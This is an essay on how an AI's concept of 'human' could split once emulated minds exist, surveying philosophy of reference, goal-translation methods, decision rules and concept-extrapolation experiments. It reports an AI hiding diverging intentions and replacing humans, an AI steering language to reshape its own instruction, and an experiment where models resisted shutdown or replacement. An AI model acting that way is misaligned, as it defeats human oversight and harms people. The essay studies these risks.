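The experiments with reinforcement learning and fine-tuning are the easiest tests of stability. Getting slightly better at school mathematics should change a model's predictions about people very little, so Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would lead us to expect its concept of "human" to stay stable. The people in these problems also do ordinary things like buying apples, and every candidate concept of "human" would include them. Even a large change in the model's activity on the words for these people couldn't show which concept it was using.

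Pretraining changes a model's predictions much more, but it starts with an untrained network, so it mostly shows concepts forming. The more worrying case is a system that already has a good concept of "human" and then learns something that makes the concept inadequate.

Researchers could test a modest version of this today by training a language model further on invented news reports and medical records from a world with many emulated minds, then comparing how the model treats emulations before and after. The documents would have to avoid saying whether emulations are human, or the model might just learn the writers' answer. Even then, the model would learn about emulations from people's descriptions, so the test would be weaker than one in which a system worked out for itself that emulations existed.

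## If "human" splits into several concepts, what does a goal about humans come to mean?

If "human" splits into several concepts, a goal about humans still has a definite meaning in cases where those concepts agree. Where they disagree, the goal can require opposite actions depending on which concept is used, and the original instruction doesn't settle which one to use. Many such splits have caused scientists little trouble because they could drop the old word and use the new ones. An AI system with a goal about humans can't do that without changing its goal.

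### Newton's "mass"

Newtonian physicists expected an object's mass to be the same for every observer, and also to give the object's momentum when multiplied by its velocity. In Einstein's theory of relativity, no single quantity does both. *Rest mass*, m₀, is the same for every observer, but an object's momentum is

p = m₀v / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is its velocity and c is the speed of light. *Relativistic mass*, m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), gives the right momentum when multiplied by velocity, but it grows with speed, so observers moving at different speeds disagree about it.

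The Earth travels round the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, relativistic mass and rest mass differ by about five parts in a billion, far too little for Newton to have noticed. At 90% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 2.3 times the rest mass.

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field asked which of the two quantities Newtonians had meant by "mass". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that there is no fact of the matter, and that "mass" *partially referred* to both.

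Under partial reference, a sentence is true if it is true on every candidate meaning, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. "An object's mass doesn't depend on its speed" is true of rest mass but false of relativistic mass, so it was neither true nor false when a Newtonian said it.

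The rule works the same way for "human". The earlier example had two candidate meanings, "organism of human descent" and "has a human-type mind". In a world that contains emulated minds, "Some humans speak Portuguese" is true under both meanings. "All humans have blood" is true under the first but false under the second, so it has no truth value.

Field's account is a reasonable one of what people's sentences meant, but it gives an AI very little help in choosing what to do. Suppose a system wants there to be as many humans as possible, and has to choose between a future with 1,000 ordinary people and one with 10 ordinary people and 10,000 emulations. The first future has 1,000 humans on either count, while the second has 10 if the system counts organisms and 10,010 if it counts minds. On Field's account, the claim that the first future contains more humans is neither true nor false, but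 the system still has to choose between the two futures.

Papineau (1996) was less worried about splits. He accepted that theoretical terms have imprecise meanings, but argued that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. That seems right about "human" today. In the earlier example, the choice between bodies and minds affected one object in a thousand before engineers built emulations and 151 afterwards, which is no longer the normal case he described.

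A theorem in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (Schurz, 2011) is also reassuring. If an old theory succeeded in some domain and its replacement succeeds there too, then under certain natural conditions, the terms responsible for the old theory's success correspond, within that domain, to terms in the new one. Schurz uses mass as an illustration. The theorem resembles Wentworth and Lorell's result about latents and has a similar limit. Among slow objects, rest mass and relativistic mass both match Newton's "mass" almost perfectly, so the match doesn't determine which of them to use for fast ones. For "human", the equivalent domain is the beings people have met so far.

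### The order in which new cases turn up

In "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), the philosopher Mark Wilson described another way for a word to survive a split in its concept. Sometimes a community settles on one candidate meaning by accident and never notices that it had a choice.

Jackman (1999) retells Wilson's main example in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. The Druids live on an isolated island where all the birds fly and nothing else does. They call these creatures "aves", and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. A Druid named Edwin sees an aeroplane overhead and calls it an ave. When it lands, he concludes that some aves aren't alive. But if he had first seen the plane on the ground, he would have said it wasn't an ave, and on seeing it take off he would have concluded that other things can fly too. In both cases Edwin thinks he is using the word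 as he always has.

The example is invented, and people might not behave so neatly. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* suggests that Edwin might stop calling the plane an ave once he saw that it wasn't alive, or not know what to call it. Wilson also gave an example from the history of zoology. Around 1820, naturalists named a zebra found in Kenya "Grant's zebra". A few years later they named a different-looking one from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They discovered only later that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. The zebras in Kenya have striped feet and those in Zimbabwe don't, so the order of exploration affected whether "Grant's zebra has striped feet" was true.

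If large amounts of platinum had entered circulation before chemists could tell it from gold, people might now recognise two kinds of gold, just as they recognise two minerals as jade. Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, explains that platinum passes the old tests for gold, such as dissolving in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. Chemists learned to distinguish the two metals in the eighteenth century, when platinum made up a tiny part of the supposed gold supply, so they did not count it as gold. Miners found huge platinum deposits in South Africa later, in the 1920s.

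Whether people count emulations as human could depend on how they first hear about them. Suppose the first emulation most people hear about is of a woman who has died, and it phones her family and remembers their holidays. Her family would probably go on calling her human and conclude that humans don't need bodies. If people instead first heard of emulations as laboratory software for predicting how a brain will respond to a drug, they would class them as programs. On learning that the programs could hold a conversation, they might conclude that some programs have minds.

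An AI system could be just as sensitive to the order of its experiences. Two identically trained copies of a system might meet emulations in different settings and extend "human" in different ways. Each might report that its concept hadn't changed, as Edwin would, so asking a system whether it still means the same thing by "human" is a poor test of whether it does.

Philosophers disagree about what a word like "ave" meant before the plane arrived. According to Jackman, Wilson analysed the Druids' early use as something like partial reference, and thought the evidence for a word's extension should come from what speakers do at the time, plus reasonable extrapolation from it. Jackman defends *temporal externalism*, the view that later usage can help settle what a word meant all along. We would say that people in 1820 were talking about Grant's zebras, even though nothing they had done by then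 ruled out that they meant the whole species.

Jackman lets later usage settle what a word meant earlier, but only within the options that earlier usage left open. The change in "girl", which once covered boys too, therefore counts as a change of meaning. If a community splits into two groups that develop a word differently, he accepts that the word originally had no determinate meaning. Such a split looks likely for "human", since people would surely disagree about emulations.

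*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that temporal externalism assumes speakers have a standing belief that allows for events nobody can foresee. Jussi Haukioja argues in *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) that speakers need only be disposed to revise how they use a word when they learn how their community later uses it. Many people who would give an AI an instruction about humans seem to have this disposition.

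Under temporal externalism, future usage determines what "protect humans" meant, so a powerful AI that can influence how people talk can help determine the content of its own instruction. For example, it could arrange for people to meet emulations by telephone. If they came to call emulations human as a result, the AI could correctly report that its makers had meant to include them. Wilson's view avoids this problem, but it implies that the instruction had no definite meaning in such cases when its makers gave it.

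### De Blanc's method for translating a goal

When a scientific concept splits, people decide how to use the old word. An AI system that revises its own world model might have to translate its goal into the new concepts itself, perhaps with nobody watching. De Blanc (2011) proposed a mechanical way to do this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

His example is an agent that understands only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, its goal no longer applies to anything in the model.

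One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which don't change when its theories do. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. An AI with the goal of receiving pictures of happy humans wouldn't have to reinterpret that goal when its world model changed, but it could satisfy the goal without any humans.

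His own method starts with two simple models, an old one O₀ and a new one O₁, each with a finite number of hidden states. A table T^x gives the probability of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent's utility function U covers only the states of O₀, so the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones to value the states of O₁. It can then give each new state the value of the old state φ maps it to, or an average of the old values if φ spreads the new state over several old ones.

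The agent looks for φ together with a second map, ψ, that goes from old states to new. A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, for instance, the agent should be able to translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The agent therefore chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

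where D is the KL divergence, added up over all the starting states. The terms containing T penalise wrong predictions about what actions do, and those containing A penalise wrong predictions about what the agent will sense.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and believes the corridor has four places. Its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

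A simple search program that made repeated small improvements from random starting points found several different solutions. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one, the second new place to the second old place, and the fourth new place to the third old place. The middle place had no counterpart, so φ split it almost evenly between the old second place (probability 0.503) and the old third (0.496). The agent's translated goal had a value of 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would want.

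This works so well partly because the goal concerned a place the agent could recognise. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second place, the same map would have assigned a value of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the middle one, so the agent would have treated the middle of the corridor as half of what it wanted.

A goal about humans is more like that second case. If an emulated mind fell between the old model's "human" and its "computer program", the method might give it half the value of a person. An agent that added up these values would trade one person for three emulations, though nobody had chosen that rate.

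The method also matches states only by what the agent can do and sense. An agent that dealt with people only through text would probably map an emulation to "human", while one that examined them with medical scanners would map it to "program". Such a mapping may be the best available guess about how the old and new models relate. But people may draw the boundary of "human" partly by what they value, and the formula includes their values only in U, which covers only the old states.

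De Blanc acknowledged that his method is ad hoc, applies only to finite models whose sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. He also suggested a view of the problem that fits "human" rather better, in which an agent might keep one model throughout but have values for only some of its states, and need to generalise to the rest. On this view, an emulated mind is a state to which nobody assigned a value, so the problem can arise without a new physics.

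One objection to the idea of an ontological crisis is that an agent can never abandon its ontology if its designers give it a fixed set of possible worlds, with a probability and a value for each. Evidence can only shift probability among those worlds. If none of them fits, the agent will either grow more confused or find some elaborate way to describe the new facts in the old terms. Its utility function still applies, so it never has anything to translate.

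The objection is correct about agents of that kind, but their designers could still have a problem. Imagine an agent whose possible worlds contain bodies and machines but no minds. It would describe an emulation, accurately enough, as a machine that produces speech, and would give it no value as a human. The agent would detect no problem, and its designers would get no warning that their choice of vocabulary had decided whether the emulation counted as human. Current AI systems also differ from such agents because they learn their concepts in training and no one writes down a value for every state. De Blanc's question therefore arises for them in a messier form than in his account or in the objection.

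### One event, opposite verdicts

Suppose a machine scans every living person, starts an emulation of each one and destroys the original bodies. An AI that counts organisms of human descent would record the extinction of humanity, while one that counts human-type minds would record no deaths.

Philosophers have argued about such cases when debating what we fundamentally are. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, compares two theories. According to *animalism*, each of us is a human organism. According to the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind or self, which normally depends on an organism but isn't identical to it. Sauchelli points out that people who write about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, seldom say which of these they mean by "humanity". Toby Ord's use of the word includes any new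 kinds of moral agents we might create. Hilary Greaves thinks it wouldn't in itself be a cause for concern if our descendants evolved into a different species.

The theories disagree in both directions. The table applies the two candidate concepts to four events, most of them adapted from Sauchelli's discussion.

| Event | Organism of human descent | Human-type mind |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations replace all bodies | Extinction | Survival |
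| Machines keep all bodies alive after every mind has permanently gone | Survival | Extinction |
| Artificial parts gradually replace everything except people's brains | Extinction | Survival |
| Our descendants become a new species with minds like ours | Survival | Survival |

In the last row, these two concepts agree, but under a third candidate, "member of *Homo sapiens*", humans would be extinct. Sauchelli considers widening that concept to include any organism suitably related to *Homo sapiens* by descent and culture. The wider concept would cover the new species but not the artificial bodies, which Sauchelli suspects many existential risk researchers would regard as a way of surviving.

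Each candidate can also divide further. Some animalists think that a human organism must be alive to exist, while others think it continues to exist as a corpse. An AI that preserved humans in the second sense could meet its goal by embalming them. Some psychological theories say that we survive only if our memories are continuous, so an event that broke everyone's memories at once could count as our end even if everybody stayed awake and healthy. Others hold that the relevant mental states need a biological brain, in which case the emulations in the first row aren't survivors. If no such brain is necessary, some advanced AI systems might count as "us", and a future that contained only them might not be our extinction. Sauchelli doubts that current systems qualify, mainly because human-like digital consciousness may not be possible.

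These theories are about what "we" are, which isn't quite the same as what "human" means. Someone could believe that they would survive as an emulation but would no longer be human. For that person, the first row describes an event in which humanity ends but nobody dies. Whether an AI should prevent it would then depend on why its designers wanted humans protected.

### Replacement with something cheaper

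An AI could bring about the outcome in the first row of the table without being hostile. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth imagines a system with alien concepts that sincerely wants to keep "humans" around. It replaces us only because something else fits its version of the concept and takes fewer resources.

Wentworth's story also assumes that the system is so much more capable than people that they have almost no bargaining power, and that it optimises hard enough to find the easier substitutes. He adds that such a system would know its goals were going to diverge from ours, which would give it a reason to hide its intentions. He thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in a world like this.

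Wentworth gives alien concepts a 10 to 20% chance, but the risk of replacement could be higher. A familiar concept could also lead to replacement if it covers something that needs fewer resources than we do, and "human-type mind" may be such a concept. Suppose a system has a million units of resources, an ordinary person needs 100 units and an emulation needs one. The system can support 10,000 people or a million emulations. If it wants as many human-type minds as possible, each ordinary person it keeps means 99 fewer minds. Many people would understand this concept and still be horrified by the result.

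The two concepts' agreement about today's beings wouldn't help either. The system looks for whatever fits its concept and takes the fewest resources, and if that is something the two concepts classify differently, the system will find it.

The argument depends on the form of the goal. A system has a reason to replace us if its goal is to maximize the number of humans, or if it has other uses for the resources we consume. It has much less reason if its only goal is to keep a fixed number of humans alive. A goal about particular people is harder to satisfy with substitutes, since an emulation of a stranger isn't your sister on any of the theories above, although an emulation of your sister might be. The argument also assumes that substitutes require fewer resources than we do, even counting the resources used to build them.

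One reader of Wentworth's post asked whether two people would have the same problem with each other, since their brains and concepts differ too. Another answered that human brains share an architecture, so ordinary people's concepts should rarely differ much. This is reassuring for most instructions, but less so for a goal about humans, because people with nearly identical brains already disagree about whether embryos are human and could easily disagree about emulations. If one of these people had overwhelming power and sincerely wanted to protect humanity, a single disagreement of this kind could be enough to cause the problem.

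### An experiment with the word "I"

Nobody can yet test what a powerful AI would do with a split concept of "human", but there is now some evidence about "I", another word with several possible referents. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) taught language models different accounts of what "I" refers to and then asked them about changes to themselves.

Hao and Ho trained five open models separately on each of five accounts of what the model is: its *weights* (the numbers that training produced), the *instance* now running, its whole *family* of related models, its *goal*, or its *preferences*. Each account had 1,200 short dialogues, which stated what the model was and what would end it, and contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements. The same event could then have different meanings under different accounts. Deleting one set of weights would end a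 model that was its weights, but not a model that was its goal, as long as some other system still pursued that goal.

The researchers then described a plan to end one of the five things while leaving the others alone, and asked each model whether it approved. Compared with the untrained models, all five versions were more likely to reject the plan that would end what they had learned to call "I". Rejections rose by 52 percentage points for the instance version, 45 for weights, 27 for family, 24 for preferences and 8 for goal. For things a version did not identify with, the average rejection rate fell in 14 of 20 cases, so the models had not become more protective in general.

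Another scenario is closer to replacing people with emulations. A maintainer proposes to shut the model down, delete its weights and pass its work to a substitute. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model approved, averaged over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Identical substitute | Unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 47 | 58 |
| Weights | 74 | 18 |
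| Family | 74 | 28 |
| Goal | 95 | 52 |
| Preferences | 84 | 13 |
| Instance | 11 | 5 |

The models that identified with something copyable mostly accepted the loss of the present copy if an identical one remained. The instance version, which counted a copy as someone else, refused whether or not one remained. Similarly, an AI with a goal about humans might accept emulations as substitutes if it valued human-type minds, but reject them if it valued organisms.

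A model's account of itself also affected how often it approved of being copied. When Hao and Ho offered to copy the model for no practical benefit, the untrained models approved in 15% of answers, while the four versions whose accounts of themselves allowed for copying approved in 42 to 53%. If something similar held for "human", an AI that took humans to be minds might favour making more emulations as well as accepting them.

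The analogy is limited because Hao and Ho told each model which referent to use, whereas the worry about "human" is that a system would pick one for itself as its world model changed. Their models also only chose between written options in imaginary situations, and another language model classified the answers. Hao and Ho trained each version once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

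The models' motive for protecting themselves may not carry over either. The dialogues contained no instruction to do so, so the motive must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the vast amount of human writing in which people try to stay alive. A model that learned a new definition of "human" would not already have such an attachment to the beings it covered. It would protect them only if its training had also given it the goal of protecting humans and that goal followed the new definition.

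## How can a system act well when several concepts of "human" remain?

A system that can't tell which concept of "human" its designers meant can avoid any plan that would be disastrous under even one plausible concept. This is safer than pursuing the most likely concept as hard as possible. But it sometimes leaves the system unable to act, and it works only if the right concept is among those the system considers. Methods that generate rival concepts and let a person choose between them have had some success, though only on small problems where the right answer was already known.

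### Five ways to spend a budget

An example with invented numbers shows how much a system's choice depends on its decision rule. The system has a budget of 1,000 and aims to create as many humans as it can. Organisms with human minds cost 10 each and emulated minds cost 0.1 each, so the system can create 100 organisms, 10,000 emulations or a mixture. It gives a weight of 0.9 to the concept "organism of human descent" and 0.1 to "human-type mind".

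The simplest rule is to count the humans under each concept and take the weighted average. A world of 100 organisms contains 100 humans under both concepts, so it scores 100. A world of 10,000 emulations scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000. The system would therefore create only emulations, even though it is 90% confident that none of them is human. It would switch to organisms only if the weight on "mind" fell below 1%.

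This rule assumes that one extra human matters equally under either concept, but nobody decided that it does. Suppose the system instead divides each count by the highest value that count could reach. The organism world then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.90, and the emulation world scores 0.10. The system now chooses the organism world instead, although the weights and prices are the same.

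A more cautious rule is to maximise the lower of the two counts. That count is 100 in the organism world and 0 in the emulation world, so the system creates organisms. Or it could minimise its largest *regret*, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan under a given concept. Creating one organism and 9,900 emulations gives a regret of 99 humans under both concepts, and no other mixture has a smaller largest regret.

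In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, suggested combining the candidates so that each has diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms. Going from 10 humans to 20 then counts for as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. With the weights above, the system spends about 91% of the budget on organisms.

| Rule | Organisms | Emulations |
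|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the counts | 0 | 10,000 |
| Weighted average of the counts as shares of their maximum | 100 | 0 |
| Highest possible lower count | 100 | 0 |
| Smallest worst regret | 1 | 9,900 |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | 91 | 909 |

A designer might reasonably choose any of the five rules, yet their results range from a world of only organisms to a world of only emulations. Designers who agreed on every weight could still choose rules that lead to very different worlds.

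### What the rules cost

A concept can dominate the weighted average just because it takes few resources to satisfy. Suppose the system gives a weight of 0.001 to "anything that can hold a conversation", and each simple chatbot takes 0.0001 units of resources. Ten million chatbots would score 10,000, ten times as much as the emulations.

Maximising the lower count has the opposite fault, because it ignores the weights. Every organism in the example has a mind, so the organism count is never the higher one, and the system would choose organisms even if it were 99% sure that "mind" was the right concept. An absurd candidate can therefore determine the outcome. For example, "organism of human descent born before 2030" fits every past use of the word "human". A system that included this candidate would eventually devote all its resources to prolonging the lives of people born before 2030 and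 none to anyone born later. To prevent this, its designers would have to set a minimum level of plausibility for candidates.

A stricter rule allows a change only if neither count falls. In a world of 100 organisms, the system could not replace one organism with 100 emulations, and in a world of 10,000 emulations, it could not replace 100 emulations with one organism. Whichever population came first would stay, which is good for those who already exist. But the rule doesn't help in an emergency where the system can save either an organism or an emulation and loses both if it does nothing.

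Adding logarithms avoids most of these problems. Each kind of being's share of the budget stays close to the weights, however cheap emulations become, and an absurd candidate with a weight of 0.001 gets only about 0.1%. Armstrong argues for this approach on the grounds that people can't say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but hardly any answer they might give would lead to a world without art or without people.

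He concedes that it fails when two candidates are directly opposed. Suppose someone tells a system to shut down every program that pretends to be human. If an emulated woman counts as human, the system must leave her running, but if she doesn't, it must shut her down, and no compromise partly satisfies both.

Filan, the interviewer, raised a more general version of this problem. A preference might reverse at an arbitrary moment, such as when the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and nothing in a person's past behaviour could rule that out. Armstrong replied that these cases should cancel out on average, because for every candidate preference that reverses, another doubles in strength. Filan objected that averaging a preference with its exact reverse leaves no preference at all. Armstrong then argued that preferences without such reversals are simpler, that other human values don't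 behave this way, and that we can consider what people say when asked whether they want their values to reverse. These are good reasons to ignore arbitrary reversals, but they don't help decide whether an emulation is human, since "organism" and "mind" are both simple concepts that many people would defend.

### When to use a narrow concept and when a broad one

Suppose we tell a learner that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits these examples, but it also includes −1 and numbers with billions of digits. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, proposes looking for a rule that is simple and also includes as few things as possible, such as "odd numbers from 3 to 19". "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" includes even less, but it isn't simple, and a system that used it could never accept a new example.

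The article applies this to a system that makes a burrito. The designers can't list every poison, but if all their examples were edible and the system stays close to them, it will probably leave out unmentioned poisons too. It should also prefer familiar methods, such as buying ingredients and cooking them, and tell the user before doing anything unusual. The boundary has to enclose real burritos rather than pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

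For a system that creates humans, a conservative concept would require both a human body and a human-type mind, since nearly all the examples have both, so emulations would not qualify. But if the system's task is to avoid harming humans, the same narrow concept is dangerous, because the system could harm anyone who differed too much from the examples. To be cautious, it would then need a broad concept that includes everything that counts as human under at least one plausible candidate.

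Some instructions require both a narrow and a broad concept of "human". A system told to keep humanity alive should use a narrow concept to check that enough humans remain, so that it can't count emulations of people toward the total. It should use a broad concept to decide whom it must not harm. If a system is told to obey humans, neither concept is clearly the cautious choice. A broad one gives power to whoever can make the most emulations, while a narrow one may ignore people who deserve a say.

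Broad protection also has drawbacks. It could stop doctors from withdrawing life support after a patient's mind is permanently gone, or stop engineers from deleting a faulty emulation. And as Arbital acknowledges, a system that searches hard enough for extreme cases can still find loopholes in a narrow concept. For example, a system creating as many humans as possible might breed very small people who need little food but still have human bodies and minds.

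The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) doubted that conservatism adds much. He argued that if designers have a process that could, given enough time, work out whether something is a burrito, a system that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will do well in training without any special method. If they have no such process, they are hoping that the system generalises as they intended, and he felt hopeless about that. Emulated minds fall into the second case, because designers could not work out whether an emulation is human, however long they inspected it.

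### Noticing a split and generating the candidates

Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down, and *concept extrapolation* for extending the goal to the new situation. He sees a continuum of cases, from recognising a car in a new colour to adopting a new theory of physics. A concept may have one clear successor or several. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat.

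He thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is fairly clear, and he notes that some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the line is unclear. Rights would be much harder to define if large numbers of Neanderthals had survived. He suggests that in such cases we could draw the boundary widely, or avoid creating beings that would blur it.

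A system can detect that a concept has split by checking whether features that used to occur together still do. Armstrong's example is a set of pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". A reward for happy pictures could therefore refer to either the face or the word. When the system learns to change the words, it should detect this ambiguity and generate both possible goals. Similarly, for "human", it should detect when counting bodies and counting minds no longer give the same total. It should compare new cases with the original examples, not just with its most recent version of the concept. Otherwise a series of small extensions, each reasonable, could lead to a concept that its designers would have rejected at the start.

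It is hard to know which features to separate. Armstrong describes pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each digit would also be enough to classify the picture. New pictures with a zero above a one show that the two digits can differ, while pictures with mismatched left and right halves would suggest a different division. So the candidate concepts a system generates will depend on which new cases it meets or imagines. Emulations would lead it to separate body from mind, and surviving Neanderthals would lead it to separate species from both.

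Armstrong thinks generating the right candidate is harder than choosing it. If a system is already choosing between videos of happy people and actual happy people, he thinks most of the problem is solved.

### Tests on games and pictures

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested his approach on a simple platform game. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which a coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin and tested the agent on 50,000 new levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, barely more often than a policy of moving right and jumping at random (55.50%). In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it.

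Their own agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward and generated two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. It got the coin 65.42% of the time when it pursued the average of the two goals, and 71.70% of the time when a person chose between them after looking at one picture for each.

A single human choice produced a real improvement, though the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The averaging agent also had an easy problem because it could usually get the coin and then go right, whereas in the budget example, money spent on organisms can't also be spent on emulations. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result.

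A published method with a similar aim had appeared a year earlier. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagined a classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand. It might have learned to recognise the animals or the backgrounds. Their method trains a network with several outputs, called heads, that all classify the training pictures correctly but give statistically independent answers on new, unlabelled ones. For two heads with predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, training minimises

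errors on the labelled pictures + λ · I(ŷ₁; ŷ₂),

where I is the information that one head's answers give about the other's, measured on the unlabelled pictures, and λ sets its importance. An optional extra term keeps each head from giving the same answer to everything. Independence works better than simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would be using the same feature. A person then labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of these right.

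They tested this method on photographs of water birds and land birds, using training images in which the background always matched the bird. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the method was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. Applying the same selection step to two independently trained networks gave only 36.0%, so the gain came from generating better candidates. With four labels from the new setting, the method outperformed two rival methods that used 128. It was also 90.4% accurate on tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative.

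*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) found that such methods are fragile. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled pictures contained the wrong mix of cases, and by up to 20 with the second-best type of network instead of the best. Generating more than two candidates brought no meaningful improvement, and if the right candidate was missing, choosing among the others could not recover it.

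Their result for perfectly correlated features matters most for "human". If the features still occur together in the unlabelled data, the method can't separate them and does no better than guessing. Bodies and minds occur together in nearly all the data anyone could collect today, so a system would need invented examples of emulations. This brings back the problem that someone has to think of them.

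Later work has made progress on parts of this. *ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) encourages candidates to disagree confidently on some new cases without forcing them to disagree where the old features still match. On several image and language tests with perfectly correlated features, it found candidates that corresponded to meaningful human concepts. It also did well at detecting when someone has tampered with a measurement instead of achieving the result it was supposed to measure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the worst-regret rule to training. It assumes designers can train the system in situations where the candidate goals differ, with a reliable reward for the right one. The paper leaves to future work the case where the right goal is unclear, as it is with "human".

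Without such situations in training, there is no general guarantee that an agent will pursue the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the training environment is consistent with two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in other environments.

### Asking people

The system could instead ask its designer which concept of "human" to use. But "ask" and "me" are themselves concepts, as Yudkowsky warns, and both can split as "human" does. "Ask" might mean waiting for an answer, predicting one, or persuading someone before recording what they say. "Me" might include an emulation of the designer, or a thousand copies of it.

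Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, takes this problem seriously but thinks people can exaggerate it. He argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that a concept only has to survive as much optimisation as a particular system applies to it. A system that consults people before acting puts much less pressure on the concept of asking than one that tries to get as many approvals as possible.

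He also gives three reasons why a very capable system may be unable to ask. The situation may be too complicated for people to understand, there may be no time, or the answer may depend on how the system explains the question. The last is a serious problem for "human". People might answer differently if the system asked whether to delete a program than if it asked whether to let Maria die, even if both questions were about the same emulation. The system couldn't choose a neutral description without already having a view on whether the emulation is a person.

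The timing of the question matters too. Almost everyone alive today is human under every candidate concept, so it is still fairly clear whom to ask. But people may be bad at predicting what they will think once emulations exist. *Models of preferences in distant situations* gives the example of a rich man who says he would save his money if he were poor, but would actually spend it. Asking him once he is poor gives a more realistic answer, but his preferences may then depend on how he became poor, and an AI could have influenced that.

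The same post suggests avoiding some situations altogether. If uploading produced people similar but not identical to the originals, human flourishing might have been lost entirely, so it may be best not to let that happen. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* makes a similar recommendation for worlds in which closely related words start to mean different things. Avoiding such situations is sensible as a limit on a system's own actions, but as a goal it would give a powerful system a reason to stop people from making emulations even if they had thought carefully and wanted to.

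Armstrong describes asking a person as a stopgap for current systems. He also mentions two alternatives, a cautious mixture of the candidate concepts and an idealised version of human feedback. The idealised feedback would itself require extending a concept.

### Extending a concept without a correct answer

Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts to new cases, but that people can still care a great deal about how they are extended. In his example, different ways of refining the same moral ideas lead to different answers about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. We may want an AI to use our way because it is ours, even if we can't describe it. In a footnote, he suggests that the same may be true when science changes, and that whether an old concept still applies could depend partly on whether people are inclined to keep using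 it.

On this view, a system could extend "human" badly even if no extension is correct. It might contradict judgements that people would keep after reflection, or ignore considerations they think important. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to be able to reason as people would, but getting them to do so when they act is harder.

He adds that unclear cases often matter less. If you value life and find a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation, the features that make you doubt that it is alive may also make you care less about it. This seems wrong for emulations. Someone could be unsure whether to call an emulation human precisely because it has a mind, and care about it very much for the same reason.

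His point about permanence is more useful. People already disagree about whether a fetus is a person, and he thinks mistakes about such questions can be very harmful but are existential only if they put us permanently on the wrong path. An AI that was unsure whether emulations are human should therefore prefer actions that people could later undo. For instance, it could store an emulation instead of deleting it, and it should not destroy anyone's body to make one. A system can avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, such as killing everybody, without a theory of emulated minds. He proposes building systems that do this first, then using them to help with the subtler questions.

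### Whose wishes count

Some proposals would have an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky called his 2004 version *coherent extrapolated volition*. In these proposals, the concept of "human" determines whose wishes the AI extrapolates as well as whom it protects.

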